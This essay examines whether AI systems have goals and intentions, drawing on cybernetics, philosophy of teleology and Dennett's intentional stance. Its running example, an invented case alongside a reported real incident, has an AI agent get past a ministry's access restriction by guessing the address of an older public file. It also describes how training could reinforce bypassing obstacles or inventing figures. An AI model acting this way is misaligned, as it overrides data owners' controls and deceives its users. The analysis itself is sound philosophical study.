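# Whether AI systems are purposeful agents: goals, intentions and deviance from norms in machines

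## The question and the words it uses

A purposeful agent is a system that acts for goals of its own. Adult humans are the standard example, and most people would include dogs but not thunderstorms. Philosophers and engineers have argued for decades over whether any machine is a purposeful agent. The question has become practical now that companies sell AI systems that browse the web, write and run code, and work through long tasks with little supervision. When such a system does something that somebody had forbidden, observers may call the event an error, a malfunction, a breach of the rules or an act of defiance. A toaster can malfunction, but nobody would seriously say that it defied its owner. Which of these descriptions fit an AI system depends on what sort of agent it is, if it is one at all.

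In an invented case, a hospital planner asks an AI system for the average wait for a hip operation in her region last year. The system requests the relevant page of the health ministry's website and gets a notice that only registered staff may view it. It then goes directly to the ministry's file server, changes the year in the address of an older, public file, receives a spreadsheet and gives the planner the correct figure. Did the system want the statistic? Did it intend to get round the block? Did it break a rule, or did it merely fail to work as its designers meant it to? The Australian government disclosed a similar, real breach in September 2026. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an agent researching public medical spending got past the restrictions on a statistics portal.

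The invented case deliberately uses neutral verbs, such as "requests" and "receives", that commit nobody to a view of what went on inside the machine. "Want", "intend" and "break a rule" each commit the speaker to a different view of it.

### Words that are easy to confuse

A goal, in the thinnest sense, is an end state towards which behaviour tends, and behaviour is goal-directed if it tends towards an end state and adjusts when something gets in the way. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and mimes plugging the nest. Its routine normally ends in a plugged nest, but it is not goal-directed in this sense because it does not adjust when the ball is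 missing. The system in the invented case did adjust, taking another route when the first was closed.

"Purpose" is more ambiguous, because a corkscrew and the person using it both have a purpose, but the corkscrew has one only because people designed it for one. Facal's (2026) report on a symposium of philosophers and computer scientists, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, includes a similar contrast from Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people work with AI. She used Aristotle's distinction between *physis* and *techne*, in which a natural being has the source of its purposiveness within it, while an artefact gets its purposes from someone outside. She placed current AI systems closer to artefacts. Much of the dispute about purposeful machines is over how strictly to read the words "of its own" in the definition of a purposeful agent.

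An intention is a state that settles what a system will do and guides its further planning and action. The planner may have had the goal of shorter waiting lists for years, but she intends something only once she has settled on doing it. The same act can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry takes from the literature, you turn on a light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Your single hand movement was intentional as turning on the light but not as alerting the burglar. In the spreadsheet case, someone could likewise grant that the system fetched the file intentionally but deny that it intentionally got round an access restriction.

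Intentionality differs from intention, despite the similar spelling. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as its nearest synonym. A belief that dinosaurs died out is about dinosaurs, and a hope for rain is about rain. The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry explains it with the image of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Intentions have intentionality, since one always intends something, but so do beliefs, fears and loves, which do not settle what anyone will do. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) defines derived intentionality as aboutness that outside parties attribute to a system and that the system does not have in itself. Ink on a road sign is about the next town only because drivers read it that way. Before asking what the AI system intended, one can ask whether anything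 inside it is about hip operations, or whether only the planner takes its words that way.

"Autonomy" has at least three uses. People who build and deploy AI agents use it to mean working with little or no human intervention, and *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) adopts this sense. Russell and Norvig use it more narrowly, saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has itself perceived. Philosophers usually mean self-government. Harry Frankfurt, for instance, held that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives, so that a person can want to be rid of a desire that moves her. The system that found the spreadsheet was autonomous in the deployers' sense, because nobody approved its steps one by one, but this doesn't show whether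 it governs itself.

The remaining terms concern standards. A norm is a standard by which behaviour counts as correct or incorrect, permitted or forbidden. A malfunction is a failure to do what a thing's design or function requires. Deviance is departure from a norm that some identifiable party holds, and it need not be illegal, harmful or intended. A violation is behaviour that breaks a norm that applies to the system, and a knowing violation requires that the system represents the norm and breaks it anyway. Whether behaviour is deviant depends on whose norm is applied. The system met the planner's standard, since the figure was right, but deviated from the ministry's. Whether it malfunctioned depends on what its developer built it to do when it met a closed page, and a system can work exactly as its training shaped it to and still break somebody's rule.

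### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists use "agent" broadly. *Intelligent Agents* defines it as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For software, the percepts may be keystrokes, file contents and network packets. An agent function assigns an action to every possible sequence of percepts, and an agent program implements that function. In the chapter's toy example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares sucks up dirt if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. One could even treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", though Russell and Norvig remark that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

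On this approach, the designer typically supplies a performance measure that defines success. A rational agent selects the action expected to maximise that measure, given the agent's percepts and built-in knowledge. If the designer scores the cleaner by the amount of dirt it collects, the rational policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. The definitions don't require the cleaner to believe or want anything.

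Philosophers usually define an agent more strictly. On the view that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes at length, an agent is something that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason. In the simplest version, a reason combines a goal with a belief about how to reach it. For example, the planner wants the figure, thinks the ministry publishes it, and so opens the ministry's site. On the usual causal theory, these mental states must also cause the action, and in the right way.

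The system that fetched the spreadsheet is an agent by the engineer's definition, but that settles almost nothing. Whether it is one by the philosopher's definition depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Some philosophers hold that we may ascribe such states wherever doing so predicts behaviour well (Daniel Dennett's intentional stance), and they see no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to machines. Realists require the right internal states with the right contents. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues require a metabolism, or something like it, by which a thing keeps itself in existence, but they don't require mental representations. Their account counts bacteria as agents and excludes present machines.

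Speakers defended these positions at the symposium that Facal reports. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher, maintained that large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and reproduce statistical patterns in text. Dominic Martin, an ethicist, thought the threshold was lower than people often assume, requiring only some representation of the world, some motivational state and a capacity to act on both. Barandiaran proposed "intelligence without agency". Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word, but Hattiangadi's claim is also about what goes on inside the models, so evidence can bear on it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes, more cautiously than she does, that there is no strong evidence for the intentionality and the forms of agency that people attribute to AI systems.

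### How a language-model agent is made and run

The system in the invented case is a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with a task and tools so that its outputs become actions. A goal could get into it at several points.

The model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pre-training, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable, which means reducing the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions *t*. Nobody writes a goal into the network at this stage. But human writing often describes people pursuing goals, such as someone who finds a door locked and tries the window, and a network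 that predicts such passages well must capture how a person's next step depends on their goal. It could thereby learn a pattern of goal pursuit that later text can activate, without having any goal that is always active.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces answers, or whole attempts at a task; a person, another model or an automatic check scores them; and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, mention its use for reducing unsafe or undesirable answers, with mixed results. Developers also use it to make models better at finishing tasks. This training could give a model a goal in the form of a standing disposition. If the scorer checks only whether the final figure is right, and attempts that bypass obstacles often get it right, then training makes the model more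 likely to bypass obstacles. But the score is the developers' standard, and it does not follow that the trained network represents the score or aims at it.

The later stages work through text and don't change the parameters. A company that deploys the model usually begins with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before anything else, such as "you are a research assistant; respect access restrictions". These instructions give the model both goals and norms in plain words. The user then adds the task, which states a goal, here to find the average wait.

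A language model on its own only produces text, and the tool loop turns that text into action. An ordinary program passes the instructions and the task to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a request in an agreed form, such as to fetch a web page or run code, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It repeats this until the output is a final answer. The notice about registered staff reached the model this way, as more text to continue from. Sub-goals that no human wrote down can appear inside the loop. Chai and Railton give the example of an agent that is asked to buy a cinema ticket and looks up show times and reviews unprompted. In the invented case, "find the file by another address" is such a sub-goal.

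Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text produced before an answer or action. The trace before the second request might have read, "The page is restricted, but the older files follow a pattern, so try the same address with last year's date." Such a passage looks like a written goal and plan. Since the model continues from its own trace, the words can affect what it does next. But they may not accurately describe what caused the action, so a trace is evidence about the system rather than a definitive account of why it acted.

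According to Chai and Railton, humans still specify most of the end goals of AI agents, while the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. The list of stages also makes "it" ambiguous in the question "did it intend to?" The word may refer to the trained network, which can serve thousands of users with unrelated tasks, or to the temporary combination of network, instructions, task and tools that dealt with one planner on one afternoon.

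### From thermostat to person

The later arguments use five examples, in rising order of complexity. The simplest is a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. If someone opens a window, it compensates, so even a thermostat's behaviour tends towards an end state and adjusts when conditions change. But it tracks only one quantity, can respond only by switching the heating, and has its target set by a person.

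A homing torpedo steers by the noise of a ship, so it turns when the ship turns. Its end state lies outside it and can move, but its means of reaching that state are as fixed as the thermostat's.

A chess program chooses the means to its end. It selects a move by evaluating and comparing positions that have not arisen and may never arise. Chai and Railton recount that AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human-designed input, and came up with entirely novel moves. Its goal was still the one its makers had set, winning, and it dealt only with the board.

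People give a language-model agent both its goal and its prohibitions in ordinary language, so the goal can be almost anything. Unlike a torpedo, such an agent may contain something that corresponds to the rule "registered staff only", which is why we can ask whether it broke the rule knowingly. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes comparing such systems on three dimensions: how rigidly they keep their preferences from task to task, how far they proceed without asking, and how persistently they pursue a goal when a first approach fails. In the spreadsheet episode, the system showed a good deal of independence and persistence, but we would have to watch it at other tasks to judge how rigidly it keeps its preferences.

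A person, at the top, can form and abandon end goals as well as means, and can judge her own motives. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at the symposium that Facal describes, called this rational agency. He distinguished it from intentional agency, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and from minimal agency, which requires only goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy.

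The order is for convenience, and it is misleading to read it as a single scale of how real a system's purposes are. Chai and Railton prefer a profile with seven entries: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system can be strong in one and weak in another. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan at all, yet it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. Frankfurt's spider, an example in the *Action* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, controls its own legs as it walks across a table, and their movements have an aim for the spider. A chess program plans far better than the spider, but it is much less clear whether winning is an aim *for* the program, and no improvement in its play would settle that question.

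### Consciousness and responsibility

Two other questions often come up with this one. The first is whether AI systems are conscious. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience such as pain or the look of red, from access consciousness, the capacity to represent one's own mental states and use that awareness to guide thought and action. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to ascribe felt experience to AI agents, but they still treat them as agents of a limited kind. They compare them to companies. A company pursues goals, outlives its members, obeys or breaks the law and pays fines, and nobody supposes that it has a unified psyche. One weakness of the comparison is that a company consists of people who have minds, and its purposes might come from theirs. Barandiaran's example of bacteria avoids this problem, but bacteria count as agents only under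 a definition that doesn't require mental states.

Some philosophers tie agency to experience, and the issue remains open. Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher whose view Facal summarises, argued that work on governance and safety can set this issue aside, because goal-directedness, long-term planning and effect on the world serve as technical indicators of agency, while consciousness has no accepted computational equivalent. That is a good reason to investigate purposes first, but it does not prove that purposes without experience are real purposes.

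The second question is moral responsibility, which requires more than purpose. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that helping to cause an event is not enough for responsibility, which also involves agency structured by reasons and commitments, and a capacity to attribute one's acts to oneself. A two-year-old who pushes a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits has a goal, finds a means and ignores a rule she has heard many times, but if she breaks the jar, we hold her parents responsible. Responsibility for the spreadsheet could likewise fall on the developer, the hospital or the planner, whether or not the software had any purposes.

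## Behaviour that aims at a goal

The least demanding test for purpose depends only on what a system does. From the 1940s onwards, engineers and philosophers tried to define purpose this way, without mentioning minds, so that one definition would cover dogs, torpedoes and whatever else people might build. They made considerable progress but had lasting difficulty with two examples, a pendulum and a cat at a mousehole. AI systems raise the same difficulties.

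### A classification of behaviour

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying objects only through their inputs and outputs. (Teleology is explanation by ends or goals.) According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of war work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

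"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its output, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A roulette wheel fails this test because its makers want it to favour no outcome. A clock also fails because, although someone built it for a purpose, its hands do not move toward any final position. A gun may serve a shooter's purpose, but it fails too because it can equally be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes, and the paper calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

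Rosenblueth and his co-authors next divide purposeful behaviour by whether feedback guides it. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. A snake striking at a frog gets no feedback during the strike, which ends before a nerve impulse could travel from eye to muscle, so it relies on signals it received from the frog beforehand. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by feedback.

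Feedback behaviour can also be predictive. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A bloodhound following a trail doesn't predict anything, because scent gives it only spatial information. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that humans might differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

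A thermostat shows the feedback loop at its simplest. Suppose it switches the heating on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. The heating warms the room, the warmer air reaches the sensor, and the sensor's reading determines whether the heating stays on. If a window is open, the heating runs for more of each hour, although the thermostat has nothing that detects windows.

For a torpedo, let *e* be the angle between its heading and the direction of the ship's noise. At each step it turns towards the noise by *k* times that angle. If the direction of the ship stays the same, the new angle is

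eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₙ.

With *k* = 0.5, an error of 10° shrinks to 5° and then to 2.5°. If the ship swerves, the angle grows and the next turn is larger. With *k* = 2.5, 10° becomes −15° (the noise is now on the other side), then 22.5°, and the torpedo swings wider each time and misses. The 1943 essay describes a light-seeking machine that fails this way. It compares the machine to patients with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouth, until the water spills.

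By this classification, the behaviour of the agent that fetched the hospital planner's spreadsheet was active, purposeful and controlled by feedback, because the refusal came back as input and changed the agent's next request. It could also be called predictive, because the agent guessed the address of a file it had not seen, though the essay discusses prediction only for paths in space and time. But "purposeful" here means little more than goal-directed. The classification groups the agent with the torpedo, whether or not either has goals of its own.

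### Taylor's objections

The weak point was the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and his colleagues admitted that their definition was vague but thought the concept too useful to drop. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out that on their definition a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. They had also left "correlation" undefined. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some relation to each other, so a stone that rolls into a ditch reaches a definite correlation with the ditch. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. We say that the torpedo's goal is the ship, and not the seabed where its wreckage ends up, perhaps only because we know that navies want to sink ships.

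Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) summarises their reply. They argued that observers can find a system's goal by experiment, placing it in different situations to see which outcome it keeps reaching. They held that purposefulness comes in degrees, and accepted that even a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel have some. They also argued that the intentions of a system's designer don't determine its goal, because a weapon could turn out to pursue people whom its designer never meant it to harm.

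They also complained that Taylor had not said what he himself meant by purpose. He conceded this and explained in a rejoinder that a purposeful agent desires something and believes that its behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief can be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that behaviour can aim at goals that are never reached.

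The example of the weapon is a good answer to the charge of reading human purposes into machines, because the weapon's behaviour doesn't match its maker's purpose. But experiments can reveal a goal only if "keeps reaching an outcome" has a definite meaning, and the 1943 essay didn't give it one.

### Plasticity, persistence and the pendulum

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel worked on that meaning between 1950 and the 1970s. Their accounts differ in detail but rest on two properties. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines both in terms of outcomes and causes only. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon finds its prey from any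 corner of a field and alters its flight when the prey moves. Persistence partly answers Taylor, because a torpedo compensates for disturbances that would take it away from the ship but not for those that would keep it from the seabed.

Nagel stated the idea more formally. He described a system by variables, one for the state of each relevant part, and supposed that the system is in some goal state *G*. A "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take the system out of *G* if the others stayed as they were. The system is "directively organized" towards *G* if, over some range of primary variations, its other parts change so as to keep it in *G* or bring it back. In a heated room, let *L* be the heat lost and *H* the heat supplied. The temperature holds steady when *H* = *L*, say at 2 kilowatts each. If opening a window raises *L* to 3, the thermostat raises the average of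 *H* to 3. If the boiler can supply no more than 5, opening every door and window may raise *L* too high for *H* to match. The wider the range of disturbances a system can correct, the more directively organised it is.

A ball in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls back to the bottom when pushed in any direction, just as a pendulum returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Some philosophers accept this and say that the ball is goal-directed to a very small degree. Nagel objected that nearly every physical process that returns to equilibrium would then count as goal-directed, so the term would no longer distinguish one kind of process from another.

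He therefore added that the variables must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this condition because its angle determines the force pulling it back. If the bob has mass *m* and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, that force is *mg* sin θ, which at 10° is about 17 per cent of the bob's weight. The Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed, meets the condition because, when the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms.

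Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), tested six readings of this requirement and found that none worked. If the system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature changes its length. If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when a magnet is placed under it. Requiring those forces to coordinate excludes a real case, the kidneys and muscles that keep mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water, since each responds only to the blood. Requiring restoring forces to be independent of disturbing forces excludes most real cases, because a working system matches its restoring forces to the disturbing ones.

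Nagel's later wording made an exception for any balance that the system's own structure brings about. Bedau replied that a bowl has structure too, because a marble no longer rolls back if the bowl is smashed. Finally, he challenged the idea that the causal link must be complicated. He imagined a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, with a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and held that it would still be just a pendulum.

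Bedau concluded that the missing ingredient was value. A marble in a bowl would belong to a goal-directed system if it served as a creature's organ of balance, although it would roll exactly as before. The example shows that the same motion can play different roles, but his account is hard to apply to machines because it requires a beneficiary with interests of its own. For a steam-engine governor, he finds that beneficiary in the people who use the engine. Studying a system's movements will not settle whether software could have a good of its own, or whether a goal that came from someone else can belong to the system.

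Another way to exclude the pendulum is to return to the 1943 requirement of negative feedback, since a pendulum has no sensor and no loop from output back to input. This requirement works well for machines that reach their goals, but it is much less clear what to say about machines that fail to reach them.

### Goals that are never reached

Plasticity and persistence are patterns of success, so they do not easily account for the pursuit of a goal that does not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. One of his examples is a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the hole is empty, there are no alternative routes to the mouse, and the cat gets no feedback if feedback means signals from the goal. Yet the cat is obviously hunting. An AI agent would be in the same position if the planner asked for a figure that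 the ministry had never compiled. It might still search the site, rephrase its query and try the archives.

One could drop the demand for success, but Scheffler thought that this led to a "difficulty of multiple goals". A cat crouching at a hole could be waiting for a mouse or for many other things. The natural repair is to ask what she would do under other conditions, such as whether she would chase a mouse if one appeared. But as Tugby explains in discussing Scheffler's case, she would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, though she was not crouching for cream. The test can fail in the other direction too. If her owner brought out some salmon just as the mouse emerged, the cat might ignore the mouse, though she had been hunting it.

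A defender can add "unless something interferes", but nobody could list every possible interference. Defining interference as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse makes the claim empty, because it then means only that she would catch the mouse unless something stopped her. Tugby suspects that the order of explanation is backwards and that the cat's goal explains what she would do. He does not claim to have proved that no repair is possible.

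Experiments can still distinguish between some rival goals. William Powers's *Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) argues that a natural control system can be organised only around effects on its own inputs, whatever an observer cares about. A thermostat is an artefact, but the point is easy to test on one. Its owner wants a warm room, but if she holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. This shows that the thermostat regulates the temperature at the sensor. An observer could not tell the two goals apart while the room and the sensor were at the same temperature.

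Other theorists tried to explain goals by a system's internal states. In 1979 Frederick Adams proposed that feedback compares the present state with an internal representation of the goal, which for a thermostat might be the position of its dial. A dial set to 20 would then fix the goal even if the room never reached that temperature. *Teleology* notes the obvious objection that a dial represents a temperature only to the people who read it. If the proposal works at all, it explains goals by states that represent something rather than by behaviour alone.

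### Behaviour that occurs because of its results

Larry Wright, another philosopher, offered a different kind of answer in the 1970s. According to him, a system does *B* for the sake of *G* if two conditions hold:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The pendulum meets the first condition but not the second. Its bob swings down because gravity pulls on it at that moment, not because such swings tend to end at the lowest point. The cat plausibly meets both. Crouching at mouseholes tends to yield mice, even if today's hole is empty, and she probably crouches because of that tendency, through her own past successes or her ancestors'. Crouching doesn't tend to yield cream, so the formula doesn't count cream as her goal. But impossible goals remain a problem for the formula. An inventor may spend years trying to build a perpetual motion machine,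 though nothing he does tends to produce one.

To apply Wright's second condition, one also has to look beyond behaviour, since the word "because" requires knowing something about the history or the mechanism that produced *B*.

In reinforcement learning, developers know part of that history. The method resembles the conditioning of animals by reward. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner used the term "operant" for behaviour that its past consequences have strengthened, and he claimed that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose". In *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism*, Jon Ringen (1976) examined this claim using an analysis of everyday goal explanations by Charles Taylor (not the Taylor of the 1950 dispute) and found fairly restricted support for it.

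A small calculation makes the connection to Wright's formula explicit. Suppose that during training a model keeps meeting closed pages, and each time it either reports failure (*A*) or tries another address (*B*). Let *p* be the probability of *B*, and let *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ be the average scores that the two responses earn. A single adjustable number *z* sets the probability through *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A standard training method, the policy gradient, changes *z* on average in proportion to

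p(1 − p)(rᵦ − rₐ).

If reporting failure always scores 0 and trying another address scores 0.6 on average, the change is positive and *B* becomes more common. The tendency of *B* to earn a better score is one of the terms that determine how often *B* occurs, so Wright's second condition clearly applies to a policy (the rule by which a trained system picks its actions).

It is harder to say what *G* is. In training, attempts that earned a high score also produced a correct figure and got past an obstacle. The formula contains only scores, so on the strictest reading *G* is a high score from that particular scorer. Correctness mattered only as far as the scorer could detect it, and if invented figures in a neat table had earned high scores, training would have reinforced invention just as much. In the planner's office, where attempts aren't scored, trying another address still tends to produce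 the correct figure but no longer tends to produce a high score, so the high score fails Wright's first condition. The correct figure meets that condition, but it helps explain the behaviour only because it was linked to the score during training.

One could put the second condition in the past tense and say that *B* occurs because it used to bring about *G*. Biologists explain organs this way when they say that hearts exist because beating hearts helped earlier animals survive. The drawback is that the system need not be sensitive to *G* now. It could keep trying other addresses out of something like habit, long after this had stopped helping anyone.

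New actions raise a further difficulty. If the agent never changed the year in a file's address during training, then training cannot have strengthened that act. It must have strengthened something more general, such as a readiness to try alternatives. We can say the agent changed the year because doing so tends to produce the spreadsheet only if some process at the time was responding to the act's likely result. A chess program has such a process when it searches through possible positions. A language model may do something comparable before it writes a request, but we can't tell from the request alone.

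So there is a fair case that a policy trained by reinforcement learning acts for the sake of a goal, at least in its general habits. But several different goals could fit Wright's formula.

### Choosing ends as well as means

Russell Ackoff and Fred Emery, two systems theorists, thought that pursuing a goal was not enough for purposefulness. Their *On Purposeful Systems* (1972) blamed the lack of recent debate on "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions", as quoted in Thomas Simon's *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976). In their terms, a goal-seeking system can vary what it does, but in any one environment it produces only one kind of outcome. Self-correcting machines such as the torpedo are goal-seeking. A heating controller that holds 20°C by day and 15°C by night has two goals, but the clock determines which one applies. A purposeful system, such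 as a person, chooses ends as well as means: it can pursue different outcomes in the same environment, and the same outcome in different ways.

Ackoff remarked in 1971 that systems researchers used the same term for different things, and "purposeful" is one such term. Rosenblueth and his colleagues applied it to torpedoes, whereas the *Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SEBoK), an online reference for engineers, follows Ackoff in reserving it for systems that are free to determine their own goals. SEBoK's *Purposive (glossary)* (2025) classes most machines and software as merely "purposive", along with humans who perform set tasks on demand. SEBoK's *Purposeful (glossary)* (2025) counts "sufficiently complex machines" as purposeful but gives no measure of sufficient complexity.

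Language-model agents are hard to classify under Ackoff and Emery's distinction. Developers often run them with some randomness in the choice of each token, so the same agent with the same instructions may stop at the ministry's notice one day and go round it the next. A roulette wheel also produces different outcomes in the same environment, and nobody thinks it chooses where the ball lands. The distinction therefore has to separate choosing an end from merely varying in outcome. A record of outcomes is not enough to do this, because two systems could stop at the notice equally often, one after weighing the planner's request against the ministry's restriction and the other more or less at random.

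The Open University's *Purposeful and purposive behaviour* says that a system's purpose is always attributed to it by someone. That is true, but it doesn't follow that all attributions are equally good. We could test the claim that a homing torpedo is trying to avoid ships by watching where it steers, and we would soon find the claim false. We could learn a lot about the planner's agent from similar tests. We could move the figure to an open page and see whether the agent still went to the file server, or plant a plausible but wrong figure and see whether it stopped looking. With enough such tests, we could even try to measure how goal-directed the agent is.

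In the original episode, however, an agent that received a page without the figure would have tried another address whether it mistook the notice for a dead link or recognised a prohibition and disregarded it. More tests might distinguish these cases, for instance by giving the agent a dead link in one trial and a notice in another. But if it responded to both in the same way, it could have seen no difference between them, or seen the difference and given it no weight.

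## Explaining a system by beliefs and goals

If an agent mistakes a notice for a dead link, it has a false belief about the page. If it recognises the notice as a prohibition and carries on, its belief is true, but it either doesn't care about the prohibition or cares more about the figure. We often explain people's actions this way, by what they believe and want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended using the same method for machines, and came to think that any system it works well enough on really does have beliefs and desires.

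### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and use the laws of nature to work out what every current in the machine will do. This would succeed in principle, but there are far too many variables, and in practice people take the physical stance towards computers mainly when something is wrong ("it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, she would ignore the materials and assume that each part works as designed. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions herself and arrive at the same move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if someone fills the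 clock with liquid helium.

Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A player's best hope of predicting a move was to take the intentional stance, which means asking which move would be most rational given the goals and rules of chess and the machine's information about the board. This stance is riskier than the design stance because it assumes both that the machine works and that it is well designed. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

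*True Believers* sets out the procedure. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett starts by ascribing to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The hospital planner's agent has received the notice, so we ascribe to it the belief that the page is closed. Its task is to find the average wait, so we predict that it will look elsewhere or report the refusal. To predict which, we would need to know how much weight it gives to access restrictions.

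The stance can also predict behaviour better than a description of bodily movements can. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose for food, and the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away. A law that links stimuli to bodily movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and jab its nose at the air. Anyone who thinks that the mouse wants food and knows where the bar is will predict a fifth step. A behaviourist might answer that the mouse learned to produce an effect, a lowered bar, rather than a movement. Dennett replies with the example of a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two displays. If he is shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, he will choose by how long the lines look, so to predict his choice we need to know his beliefs about the lines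 as well as their lengths.

Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals assumes that the system is rational, so it cannot explain where the rationality comes from. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, which theorists have to repay by finding mechanisms that produce rational behavior without an inner reader to interpret messages. He also conceded that successful predictions don't confirm any particular account of the mechanism, since they weren't based on one.

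### When a pattern is real

Successfully predicting a system's behaviour from beliefs and desires doesn't settle whether the system has them or they are only part of our description of it. In 1971 Dennett didn't think this mattered, because the player could call what she ascribed to the computer beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still predict the same moves. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended the reality of such beliefs with an example made of dots.

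Ten rows of ninety dots each, in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, form a frame with five black bars. Sending a frame of this size dot by dot takes 900 bits, whatever it looks like. Dennett calls this dot-by-dot description the bit map. If random noise has changed only nine dots, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so the exceptions need 90 bits and the rule perhaps a few dozen more. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

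Noise wears the saving away by degrees. If each dot has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, information theory gives the shortest average description of the errors as

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

This comes to about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise and 730 at 25 per cent, where the bars are still visible. At 50 per cent it is 900 bits, and there is no longer a pattern.

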